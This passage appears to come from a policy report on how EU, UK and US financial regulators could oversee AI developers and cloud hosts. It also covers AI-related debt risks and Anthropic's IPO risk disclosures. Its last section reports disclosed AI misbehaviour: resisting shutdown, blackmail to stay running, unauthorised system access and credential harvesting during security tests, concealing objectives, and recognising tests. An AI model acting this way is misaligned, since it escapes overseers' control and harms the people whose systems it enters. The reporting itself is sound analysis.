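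- the importance of those firms, especially whether systemically important institutions rely on the supplier;
- whether firms rely on it for critical or important functions, either directly or through subcontractors;
- how difficult it would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving data and work elsewhere is hard.

To designate critical technology suppliers, the European Supervisory Authorities start with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. A supplier has six weeks to object before its designation as critical becomes final. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists several exclusions, including suppliers that serve only their own corporate group and financial firms that provide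 technology to other financial firms.

The first list, published on November 18, 2025, named 19 companies. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* still put the total at 19 in July 2026. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, so the next one was due in November 2026.

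No company is on the first list as an independent model developer. Google trains frontier models, but the authorities designated its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet the first two criteria most easily, since so many large firms use their models, but the third is harder for them to meet. In the British survey, 80 percent of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. If banks elsewhere in Europe are similar, few of their critical functions would stop when a model stopped working.

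It is unclear whether developers meet the fourth criterion. A bank can send its queries to another developer's model more easily than it can move its records to another cloud. However, models respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to retest its systems after switching, and in an emergency it would have little time to do so. Developers will come closer to meeting both criteria as banks give agents more to do.

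#### What the overseer can do

Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, chosen from the three authorities. Under Article 35, the overseer can demand documents, investigate and inspect the supplier, and require reports on what the supplier has done in response. It can also make recommendations on matters such as security, patching and subcontracting.

If the supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report back, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would face a maximum penalty of €1 million a day and about €182 million in total. One such penalty can cost any supplier at most about half a percent of a year's turnover, which a large cloud company could afford.

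The penalty doesn't apply if a supplier rejects a recommendation. Under Article 42, the supplier has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. The overseer can publish an inadequate explanation. National authorities, or the ECB for the largest euro zone banks, then tell the financial firms about the risk and expect them to deal with it.

As a last resort, those authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service until the supplier has addressed the risk, or to end their contracts. This threat is serious because the supplier could lose an entire industry's business. But the authorities must consider whether suspension would disrupt the banks' operations, and it very likely would if few banks had tested a replacement. The threat is therefore less believable when banks depend heavily on the supplier.

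### The UK regime: designation by judgement

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the recommendation of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) or the FCA. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must also consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to respond.

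The word "confidence" makes the test fairly broad. An outage that stopped customers from seeing their balances could satisfy it even if no bank lost much money. But officials intend to use the power sparingly. The power grew out of concern about cloud hosting, which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024).

The regulators' rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but applied to no company until July 13, 2026, when the Treasury designated the European or British companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services. The Treasury had found that two-thirds of British firms relied on the same four clouds, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026). On November 17, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according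 to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). These five companies supply investment software, market data and payment services, among other things.

A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* likens to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. More detailed rules cover the company's governance, cyber resilience, supply chain, system changes and incidents, and what happens when a service ends. The regulators can collect information, make further rules and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The Act also lets them give a company directions, publicly censure it and restrict its right to supply financial firms.

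These powers apply only to services that could threaten the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of those services, so the relevant harm is disruption. British regulators have stronger authority over the supplier than American examiners do, but they can examine a narrower range of subjects. An American examiner can consider anything that would matter if the bank did the work itself.

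In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that finance relies on most. After the July announcement, the committee added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The committee had also accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

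The committee is right that a developer could meet the test, and the Treasury would not need new legislation to designate one. Waiting may still be reasonable while banks keep models in supporting roles, but dependence could grow faster than officials can act. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of respondents rated critical supplier dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected to do so within one to three years. The first designations came three years after Parliament created the power.

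### One bank, one model, three regulators

Suppose an international bank uses Claude to summarise loan files in New York, Frankfurt and London. It buys access through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon runs the model on its own servers under a licence from Anthropic. (The contract terms here are assumptions, and real ones vary.)

In New York, the task is clerical and involves financial data, so the bank's agency can examine how Amazon performs it. An examiner could ask whether the summaries leave out missed payments, who can read the files, whether Amazon keeps copies, and how the bank finds out when the model is replaced with a new version. Anthropic would be harder to examine. The Act covers services that a bank has others perform "by contract or otherwise", and an agency could argue that "or otherwise" includes a subcontractor's work. But a company that has only licensed a finished model to Amazon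 arguably performs no service for the bank, and is closer to a firm that makes spreadsheet software.

Amazon's European cloud company is on the DORA list of critical technology providers. Its lead overseer could ask how Amazon tests a new version of Claude before offering it to banks, and how it would keep the service going if Anthropic withdrew the model. The overseer could also ask to see Amazon's agreement with Anthropic. It could recommend that Amazon avoid a further subcontract only if the subcontractor were outside the EU, the work supported a critical or important function, and the arrangement posed a clear and serious risk to financial stability. Summarising loan files would rarely meet these conditions.

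Anthropic could be designated even if banks used Claude only through Amazon, because Article 31 counts reliance through subcontractors. But banks have to record subcontractors in their registers only where those companies underpin services for critical or important functions. If a thousand banks used Claude through Amazon for loan summaries and all classed that work as neither critical nor important, the registers would show none of their reliance on Anthropic.

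The regulators in London would first have to establish that Amazon's model service is among the systemic services they oversee. Storage and computing power plausibly are, but a tool for summarising documents may not be. If the model service is included, Amazon has to manage the risks from its own suppliers, and the regulators could ask what would happen if Anthropic stopped supporting the model and how Amazon would reverse an update that made the service fail. The bank and its supervisor would be responsible for dealing with a model that runs without interruption but writes mediocre summaries.

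The answers change with the way the bank buys the model:

| How the bank gets the model | Whose work a US agency can examine | Whom EU and UK regulators oversee directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon | Amazon's | Amazon, with Anthropic as a subcontractor |
| GPT through Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft, with OpenAI as a subcontractor |
| Gemini through Google Cloud | Google's | Google's cloud company, which belongs to the same group as the developer |
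| Claude or GPT directly from the developer | Anthropic's or OpenAI's | No supplier, unless officials designate the developer |

(The US column assumes that the Act covers the task, and the UK part of the last column assumes that the model service is systemic.)

If a US bank buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, its federal regulator can examine the supplier's work for the bank under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, without first designating the supplier. EU and UK rules require banks to secure access, audit and exit rights in their contracts, and unless the supplier has been designated, supervisors can check only whether the banks have done so.

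None of the three laws covers the model's release, and neither do the powers over banks. An overseer might learn a good deal about Claude from Amazon, but its purpose would be to protect the bank's service. If the model helped a criminal attack a hospital while the bank still received its loan summaries on time, the overseer would have no reason under these laws to intervene.

### Does designation favour the companies it covers?

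Designation could look like an official endorsement. A bank's purchasing team may prefer a supplier that regulators inspect to a smaller rival that they don't, which would strengthen the companies whose size caused the concern. Large suppliers can also spread the cost of compliance over many customers. The London Stock Exchange Group and Google Cloud publicly welcomed their designations under DORA, and Form3 welcomed its own in Britain, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. DORA also lets a supplier that is not on the list apply to join it, so EU legislators evidently expected some to want designation.

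The British minister Rachel Blake told the Treasury Committee in a letter that designating a supplier as a critical third party "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of its services (quoted in Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). Financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers. The regulators' rules also forbid a designated company from suggesting that it has their approval.

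The reply is correct in law, and there is evidence that banks should take it seriously. In November 2026, the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on a single provider, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Both companies' cloud businesses are on the British list. But purchasing teams may not read designation so carefully. Most firms in the survey already relied on suppliers' assurances about systems they did not understand well, and they could easily treat oversight by three regulators as another assurance.

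The objection that designation entrenches incumbents is weaker in the cloud market, because the largest hosts were dominant before they were designated. Smaller rivals also avoid the cost of compliance. DORA's overseers can reduce lock-in, since they assess how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere.

The objection is stronger for AI models. The companies that host the models are designated and most developers are not, so a cautious European bank has a reason to buy Claude from Amazon, which already answers to financial overseers, rather than from Anthropic. Designating Anthropic and OpenAI would remove the hosts' advantage over them, but it could give them the same advantage over smaller developers.

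## Could the US stability council designate an AI developer?

Under current law, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) almost certainly cannot designate an AI developer. The Dodd-Frank Act allows FSOC to put a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision only if finance makes up at least 85 percent of its business. Anthropic, for example, sells access to AI models rather than financial services. Its collapse could still hurt banks, because it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with suppliers in an industry that has borrowed heavily to expand. FSOC's member agencies can act on that risk, mainly through the banks that lend to the industry.

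### Section 113: the vote and the two grounds

Section 113 gives FSOC its strongest power, designation. Under the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, a designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair. When all ten voting seats are filled, at least seven members must vote in favor, and the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council, can veto the designation.

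FSOC can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, or if the nature, scale, concentration or interconnectedness of its activities could do so, even if the company is healthy. The second ground looks well suited to AI, since a profitable developer whose model ran inside thousands of banks could pose a threat through concentration alone.

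FSOC must also weigh ten listed factors, including leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures and reliance on short-term funding. The company has 30 days to request a hearing after it receives written notice. In an emergency, FSOC can waive the notice and hearing requirements but must tell the company within 24 hours.

A designated company must meet standards that the Federal Reserve sets under section 165, including those for capital, liquidity, risk management and planning for its own orderly failure. These standards would only partly suit an AI developer. The Fed could make Anthropic hold more cash against its commitments, but it would have a much weaker basis for telling the company which models to release.

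### Why Anthropic fails the 85 percent test

Both grounds apply only to a "nonbank financial company". Section 102 of the Act defines this as a company that gets at least 85 percent of its consolidated revenue from activities that are "financial in nature", or has at least 85 percent of its consolidated assets related to them. Lending, insurance and securities dealing are typical examples of such activities.

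Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal, which took its figures from the company's amended prospectus. To pass the revenue test, 85 percent of that, or about $28.3 billion, would have to come from financial activities. FSOC could point out that these include processing financial data, the argument that helps bank examiners reach AI suppliers under the Bank Service Company Act. But it is implausible that a company selling a general-purpose product earns that much of its revenue from such processing. Interest on its cash would not make up the difference either. At an assumed 4 percent a year, Anthropic's $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments would earn about $4 billion in nine months, or 11 percent of revenue and interest combined.

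The assets test is harder to apply. If that $131.8 billion counted as financial, Anthropic would meet the test as long as its other assets were worth less than about $23 billion. The November listing, including a private placement, then raised another $107.3 billion. However, the test counts only assets related to financial activities, and a company that keeps its investors' money in Treasury bills until it pays for chips is not in the business of finance. If that money counted, Anthropic's status could change whenever it raised or spent a large sum. A neighbouring clause on evasion also supports excluding it, because that clause leaves "internal treasury, investment, and employee benefit functions" out of financial activities. The exclusion applies only to that clause, but a court would probably find it persuasive.

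A developer could become indispensable to every American bank and still fail the test, because the test considers only the company's own activities. The evasion clause doesn't help much, because it lets FSOC reach only the financial activities of companies that fall below the threshold and have organised themselves to escape supervision. If Anthropic set up a disguised lending business large enough to threaten the financial system, the Fed could supervise the lending but would have no authority over Claude.

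### MetLife and the 2026 guidance

Even an obviously financial company can defeat a designation in court. FSOC has used section 113 on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down MetLife's designation as arbitrary and capricious. She found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without explanation by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. She also faulted FSOC for assuming large losses to MetLife's counterparties without estimating them properly, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by October of that year FSOC had released the other three companies.

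A designated AI developer could make similar arguments, and probably stronger ones. FSOC could draw on decades of insurance failures when it assessed MetLife, but no AI developer of Anthropic's size has failed.

FSOC's guidance has changed repeatedly on the points Collyer raised. The 2019 version required a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of the likelihood of distress, and the 2023 version dropped both. On March 25, 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose restoring them. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), FSOC would start by looking at risky activities across the whole market and asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that did not work. Before designating it, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat.

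The proposal would also raise the threshold for a "threat" to financial stability. In 2023 FSOC interpreted the word as covering events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. It now proposes to require harm great enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the changes would make designation a longer and more difficult process.

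The proposal does not appear to be final. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of FSOC's July 15 meeting reported that members would keep working toward a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the official account of the next meeting on September 29, records votes only on the budget and the previous minutes. The 2023 guidance applies until FSOC adopts a replacement.

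As an example of a suitable case for designation, the 2019 guidance, which the proposal largely revives, gave a company whose dangerous activities fall outside the authority of financial regulators. That description fits an AI developer fairly well, but the 85 percent threshold is in the statute, so guidance cannot change it.

### Title VIII and the case for designating cloud hosts

Title VIII of Dodd-Frank gives FSOC a separate power to designate "financial market utilities", the systems through which banks and brokers complete their transactions. FSOC designated eight in 2012, including the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of who owns most American securities. Klarman and Conner proposed using this power to designate Amazon, Microsoft and Google because so much of finance depends on their cloud services.

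Their argument is about whether the companies are systemically important, but FSOC must first find that a company is a financial market utility. The U.S. Code's *Payment, Clearing, and Settlement Supervision* defines this as a company that runs a system linking many parties for the purpose of "transferring, clearing, or settling" their payments, securities trades or other financial dealings. Clearing means working out what each side of a trade owes, and settling means making the final exchange. A clearing house may run its software on Amazon's computers, but the clearing house operates the system, and Amazon rents computers to anyone for any purpose. Supplying something essential to a clearing house does not make Amazon a financial market utility, just as it does not make the clearing house's electricity company one.

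FSOC could make a better argument from another part of Title VIII, which lets it designate payment, clearing or settlement *activities*. These can include the "transmittal and storage of payment instructions", which cloud hosts arguably perform for banks. Only the activities of financial institutions count, but for this purpose the term includes any company engaged in financial activities, with no 85 percent threshold, so a host that processes payment data might qualify. The host would reply that the bank carries out the activity and merely rents the machines. The argument is weaker still for Anthropic while banks use Claude to summarise and draft. It would be stronger if banks let AI agents send payment instructions.

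Section 807(b) is narrower and has a clearer legal basis. When another company performs a service "integral" to a designated utility, the utility's supervisor can examine that service as if the utility performed it on its own premises. If a designated clearing house relied on Claude to decide which transactions to hold back as suspected fraud, its supervisor could examine how the model made those decisions and what happened when it was unavailable. The supervisor could not use the section to examine a tool that drafts the clearing house's emails, because that would not be integral, or to examine Anthropic's work for anyone else.

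### Recommendations, and a bill that lapsed

Under section 120, FSOC can recommend that a financial regulator apply stricter standards to an activity. For example, it could advise the banking agencies to require more collateral for loans secured on AI chips. The recommendation is not binding, but the agency must adopt it, adopt something similar that FSOC accepts, or explain its refusal in writing within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* found that FSOC had used this formal power only once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012.

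The proposed guidance adds a less formal step, in which FSOC would write to an agency about a risk and ask for a plan by a set date. Both methods work only where an agency already has authority. No financial regulator has general authority over the training or release of models, so FSOC would have to ask Congress to create that authority.

Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy tried to push FSOC further by introducing the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act in December 2023. FedFin's *AI Financial Risk, Rules* summarises the bill as requiring FSOC to study AI's risks to financial stability quickly and then follow up through designations and agency action. The bill never left committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

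### How a developer's failure could spread

By the time of its prospectus, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic held almost twice that much cash in September, so a sudden default looks unlikely. Its ability to meet the remaining $825.6 billion is harder to judge. The real schedule may be quite different, but if that sum fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The company therefore needs either continued growth or new money from investors.

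If Anthropic's revenue stalled in a few years and it could not honour half its contracts, cloud companies would lose a customer for whom they had built or leased data centres. Amazon and Google would also lose as shareholders, since each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC would lose both chip business and money on the shares they bought in the private placement.

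Smaller companies that own data centres might then miss payments on their loans. Their lenders could seize the chips and sell them, but many lenders would be selling at once, so prices would fall. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that some of the industry's obligations are guarantees of the resale value of specialised chips. Companies that had given those guarantees would have to pay just as new orders dried up.

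The losses would be far smaller than $895.4 billion if suppliers could find other customers, which depends on why Anthropic failed. If a rival developer had taken its business, suppliers could rent or sell the rival the computers it would need. If customers had decided that AI was worth less than they had thought, every developer would be cutting back at the same time. Only the second case looks like a threat to the whole financial system, and Anthropic's failure would then be one result of a wider downturn.

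The official assessments of 2026 are mostly about this wider fall. The Federal Reserve's stability report of November 13 found that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, according to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*. That was nearly a third of all borrowing by highly rated companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. Seven large technology companies also had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and almost $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, as Mint reports. (These sums should not be added to Anthropic's, since a cloud company may have signed a lease in order to serve Anthropic.)

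The largest US banking groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI sector. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists the borrowers as large technology firms, data-centre developers, financing vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities. Much of that money is probably safe, because a loan to a highly profitable technology company is much less risky than one to a data-centre developer with a single tenant.

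The Fed reasoned that ties between large and small companies could help, because the largest could absorb losses before they reached the financial system. It did not predict a crisis, but it said the same ties could leave those companies with exposure "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which met in Basel on November 16 and 17, warned that AI debt could lead to defaults if revenue or valuations disappointed. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB raised similar concerns that week, as did Fed policymakers in their minutes.

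The Fed's report included a survey in which 87 percent of market contacts named AI as a risk, up from 50 percent in the spring. This widely reported figure deserves less weight because it represents 20 of only 23 respondents.

### Acting on the lenders

Regulators can't order Anthropic to sign fewer contracts, but they can make sure banks would survive if Anthropic broke the ones it has. Stress tests are the most flexible tool. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and sets part of their capital requirements accordingly. The Fed could add a collapse in AI spending to that scenario, with falling chip prices and empty data centres.

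In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but it would delay the full effect of an AI scenario even if the risk were growing fast. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily, and its projected loss of capital rises from 3 percent of those assets to 5 percent when the Fed adds the AI collapse. Averaging would give 4 percent, so the bank would need $10 billion less capital in the first year than the new result alone implied.

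Concentration limits are a poorer fit. They generally cap the largest banking groups' exposure to a single counterparty at 25 percent of core capital. A bank with $100 billion of core capital could lend up to $25 billion to one company, but it could also lend $10 billion each to a cloud host, a chip company and four data-centre owners that all depended on the same developer. The Fed's rules do require banks to count some economically dependent borrowers as one. One sign of dependence is that a borrower gets at least half its revenue from another. That test would catch a data centre with one tenant if the bank also lent to the tenant, but it would probably miss looser ties.

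Supervisors can also demand more capital from an individual bank, or the Fed can raise the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement for large banks when risks are building. The buffer is blunt because it depends on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, so a bank would need more capital for lending to farmers as well as to data centres.

The American examination rule that makes slow patching hard to challenge is less of an obstacle here. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, describes the rule as focused on material financial risk, and a large concentration of loans to one industry is such a risk.

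Section 113 might work on private-credit funds, which lend investors' money and do not face bank capital rules, though none of these other tools works well on them. A large private lender would easily pass the 85 percent test that Anthropic fails, so FSOC could more easily designate a company that finances data centres than one that trains models in them. FSOC would still have to show that the lender could threaten the whole financial system, and the current council seems unlikely to try.

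### A macroprudential regime built for AI

Macroprudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a sector, even when each company looks sound. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes such a regime for frontier AI, limited at first to systems that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to expert groups with prepared plans. Developers would also face safety requirements that rise with risk, as a bank's capital requirement does.

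Three measures would set those requirements. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous model, and R is its reach into other systems and users relative to the most widely deployed model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, the score is 8. If the developer connects the model to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40 and the developer has to apply stronger controls, even though the model itself has not changed.

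The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta's provisional weights for access are 1 for testers who can examine a model's internals and 0.2 for those who can use only its public interface. A thousand hours of fully independent testing through that interface would count as 200. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Developers whose failure would have wide effects would become "systemically important AI institutions", with stricter duties across all their models.

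Because the formula scores autonomy against the current leader, every model could become twice as autonomous and keep the same value of A. The formula would then miss the kind of sector-wide change it is supposed to detect. Mehta adds other warning signs, including results from tests of dangerous capabilities, and the regime would have to rely heavily on them. Developers could also game the measures, as banks have gamed risk weights. To counter this, Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits.

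#### Bank runs and model failures

The comparison with banking holds best for shared weaknesses. In 2008 many banks held similar mortgage assets, so a fall in prices hit them together. AI developers may share training data, cloud hosts and software tools, and an attack that works on one model may work on others. In either industry, a supervisor that looks at each firm separately could miss weaknesses that firms share.

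The comparison with banks is much weaker for runs. A bank lends out deposits for years and cannot get the money back in a day, so depositors can ruin a solvent bank by withdrawing their money because they expect others to do so. Deposit insurance works because it removes the reason to run. Fear does not cause a dangerous flaw in an AI model, and reassuring users would not repair it. Nor does the model become more dangerous for the remaining users when others leave.

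A bank run is a closer analogy for a developer's financial risk. If business customers feared that Anthropic would fail, they might move to a rival, and the lost revenue would make failure more likely. But Anthropic has no depositors, and its large cash holdings would give it time to respond.

Mehta acknowledges several other differences. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities so exactly. Markets do not continually reprice the risk of a developer's models. Capabilities can change within weeks, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but no equivalent rescue exists for a model that has already caused harm.

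A bank's capital buffer also differs from testing in that it absorbs losses after they happen, so $10 billion of capital can cover $10 billion of bad loans. Ten thousand hours of testing may make an AI accident less likely but would not cover the resulting losses. A regime for AI would need insurance or some other source of compensation for that.

The reporting regime would also need a law to make it mandatory. Mehta suggests sending reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and using the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the technical evaluator, but neither can require developers to report AI incidents. The regime would therefore begin as a voluntary pilot.

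## Anthropic's stock-market listing and what disclosure law reveals

Anthropic came under US disclosure law by choosing to sell shares to the public. It had to tell investors in writing what could go wrong with the company, and buyers can sue if that account was false.

To list its shares, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, most of which is the prospectus that investors read. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on June 1, 2026, so that SEC staff could review it before the public saw it. Reporters obtained a copy in September, and Anthropic published the filing on October 26. The staff comment on whether a filing is complete and clear, not on whether the shares are a good investment or the product is safe. The SEC normally releases those comments no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so people who bought shares on the first day could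 not see which passages the staff had questioned.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company sold 956 million of them at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in its listing in June.

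### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning that drew the most attention was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic linked this danger to systems that people misuse or turn into weapons, and to highly autonomous systems. Anthropic also acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization", a phrase Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

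Other passages deal with misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Anthropic told investors that models could resist being shut down, or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

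That assurance depends on Anthropic's ability to detect such things, which Anthropic conceded elsewhere in the filing may decline. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. They may also recognise when someone is testing them. In the September draft Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

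Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and carry out more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that a misaligned model doing this work could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's own systems or into the training of later models. According to CBS News, such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive faster than Anthropic could evaluate them. The blog thezvi, which examined the filing closely, describes this kind of self-improvement as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claimed it would lose to rivals without it. If so, Anthropic's business depends on a process that could spread hidden flaws from one model to the next.

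The insurance warning is less dramatic but probably more useful to an investor. Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover the harm. The company would then have to pay claims from its own assets, and victims would get nothing more once those ran out.

### What critics found missing

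Critics disagreed about which risks deserved more attention. thezvi complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The grammar matters legally because if a company writes that people have concerns about extinction, the sentence is true as long as somebody has them, whatever the company believes.

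Some people at Anthropic have been much blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent within the decade. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor learns more from these estimates than from a statement that something "could" happen.

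Anthropic probably did not have to include the views of its head of alignment science in its registration statement. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A shareholder could argue that his views are such a fact. Anthropic could answer that his views were already public, and that he was estimating the danger from AI in general rather than from Claude.

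The September draft also gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, the Hindustan Times reports. The company had separately said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. One week is limited evidence, but if Anthropic regularly published a figure like this, investors could check whether safety work was growing as fast as the rest of the company.

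In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, says the more immediate issue is what "model misbehavior" means for whether AI companies can scale. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* focuses on ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that regular use could affect mental health and cognitive development in ways nobody fully understands, and that it might discover some capabilities only after releasing a model. Securities law puts those warnings in a document for people buying shares, which a teenager using Claude has no reason to read.

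### SpaceX's shorter list

Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14 percent, compared with 28 percent of Anthropic's. SpaceX's risk factors also had to cover rockets and satellites. Although both companies own a frontier developer, the smaller share does not by itself show that SpaceX was less candid about AI.

The length of a company's risk disclosures doesn't show how dangerous the company is. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, 50,400 in that of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's. Length depends heavily on how cautious the lawyers are and how new the business is. The comparison does show how much freedom companies have in deciding how fully to describe similar technology.

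AI safety groups described their concerns about SpaceX in a letter to its investors. Such a letter can add to what investors know, but the groups have no right to inspect the company's models or records, and SpaceX has no duty to answer them.

### The rules behind the text

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for company filings, requires a discussion of the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company must explain in plain English how each risk affects it, under clear headings. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC introduced the summary requirement in 2020, partly to encourage shorter sections. Anthropic's section is six times as long as the 15-page threshold.

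Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost, or to describe what the company is doing about it. Anthropic can therefore comply by explaining that its models might conceal their objectives, without reporting how often they did so in tests.

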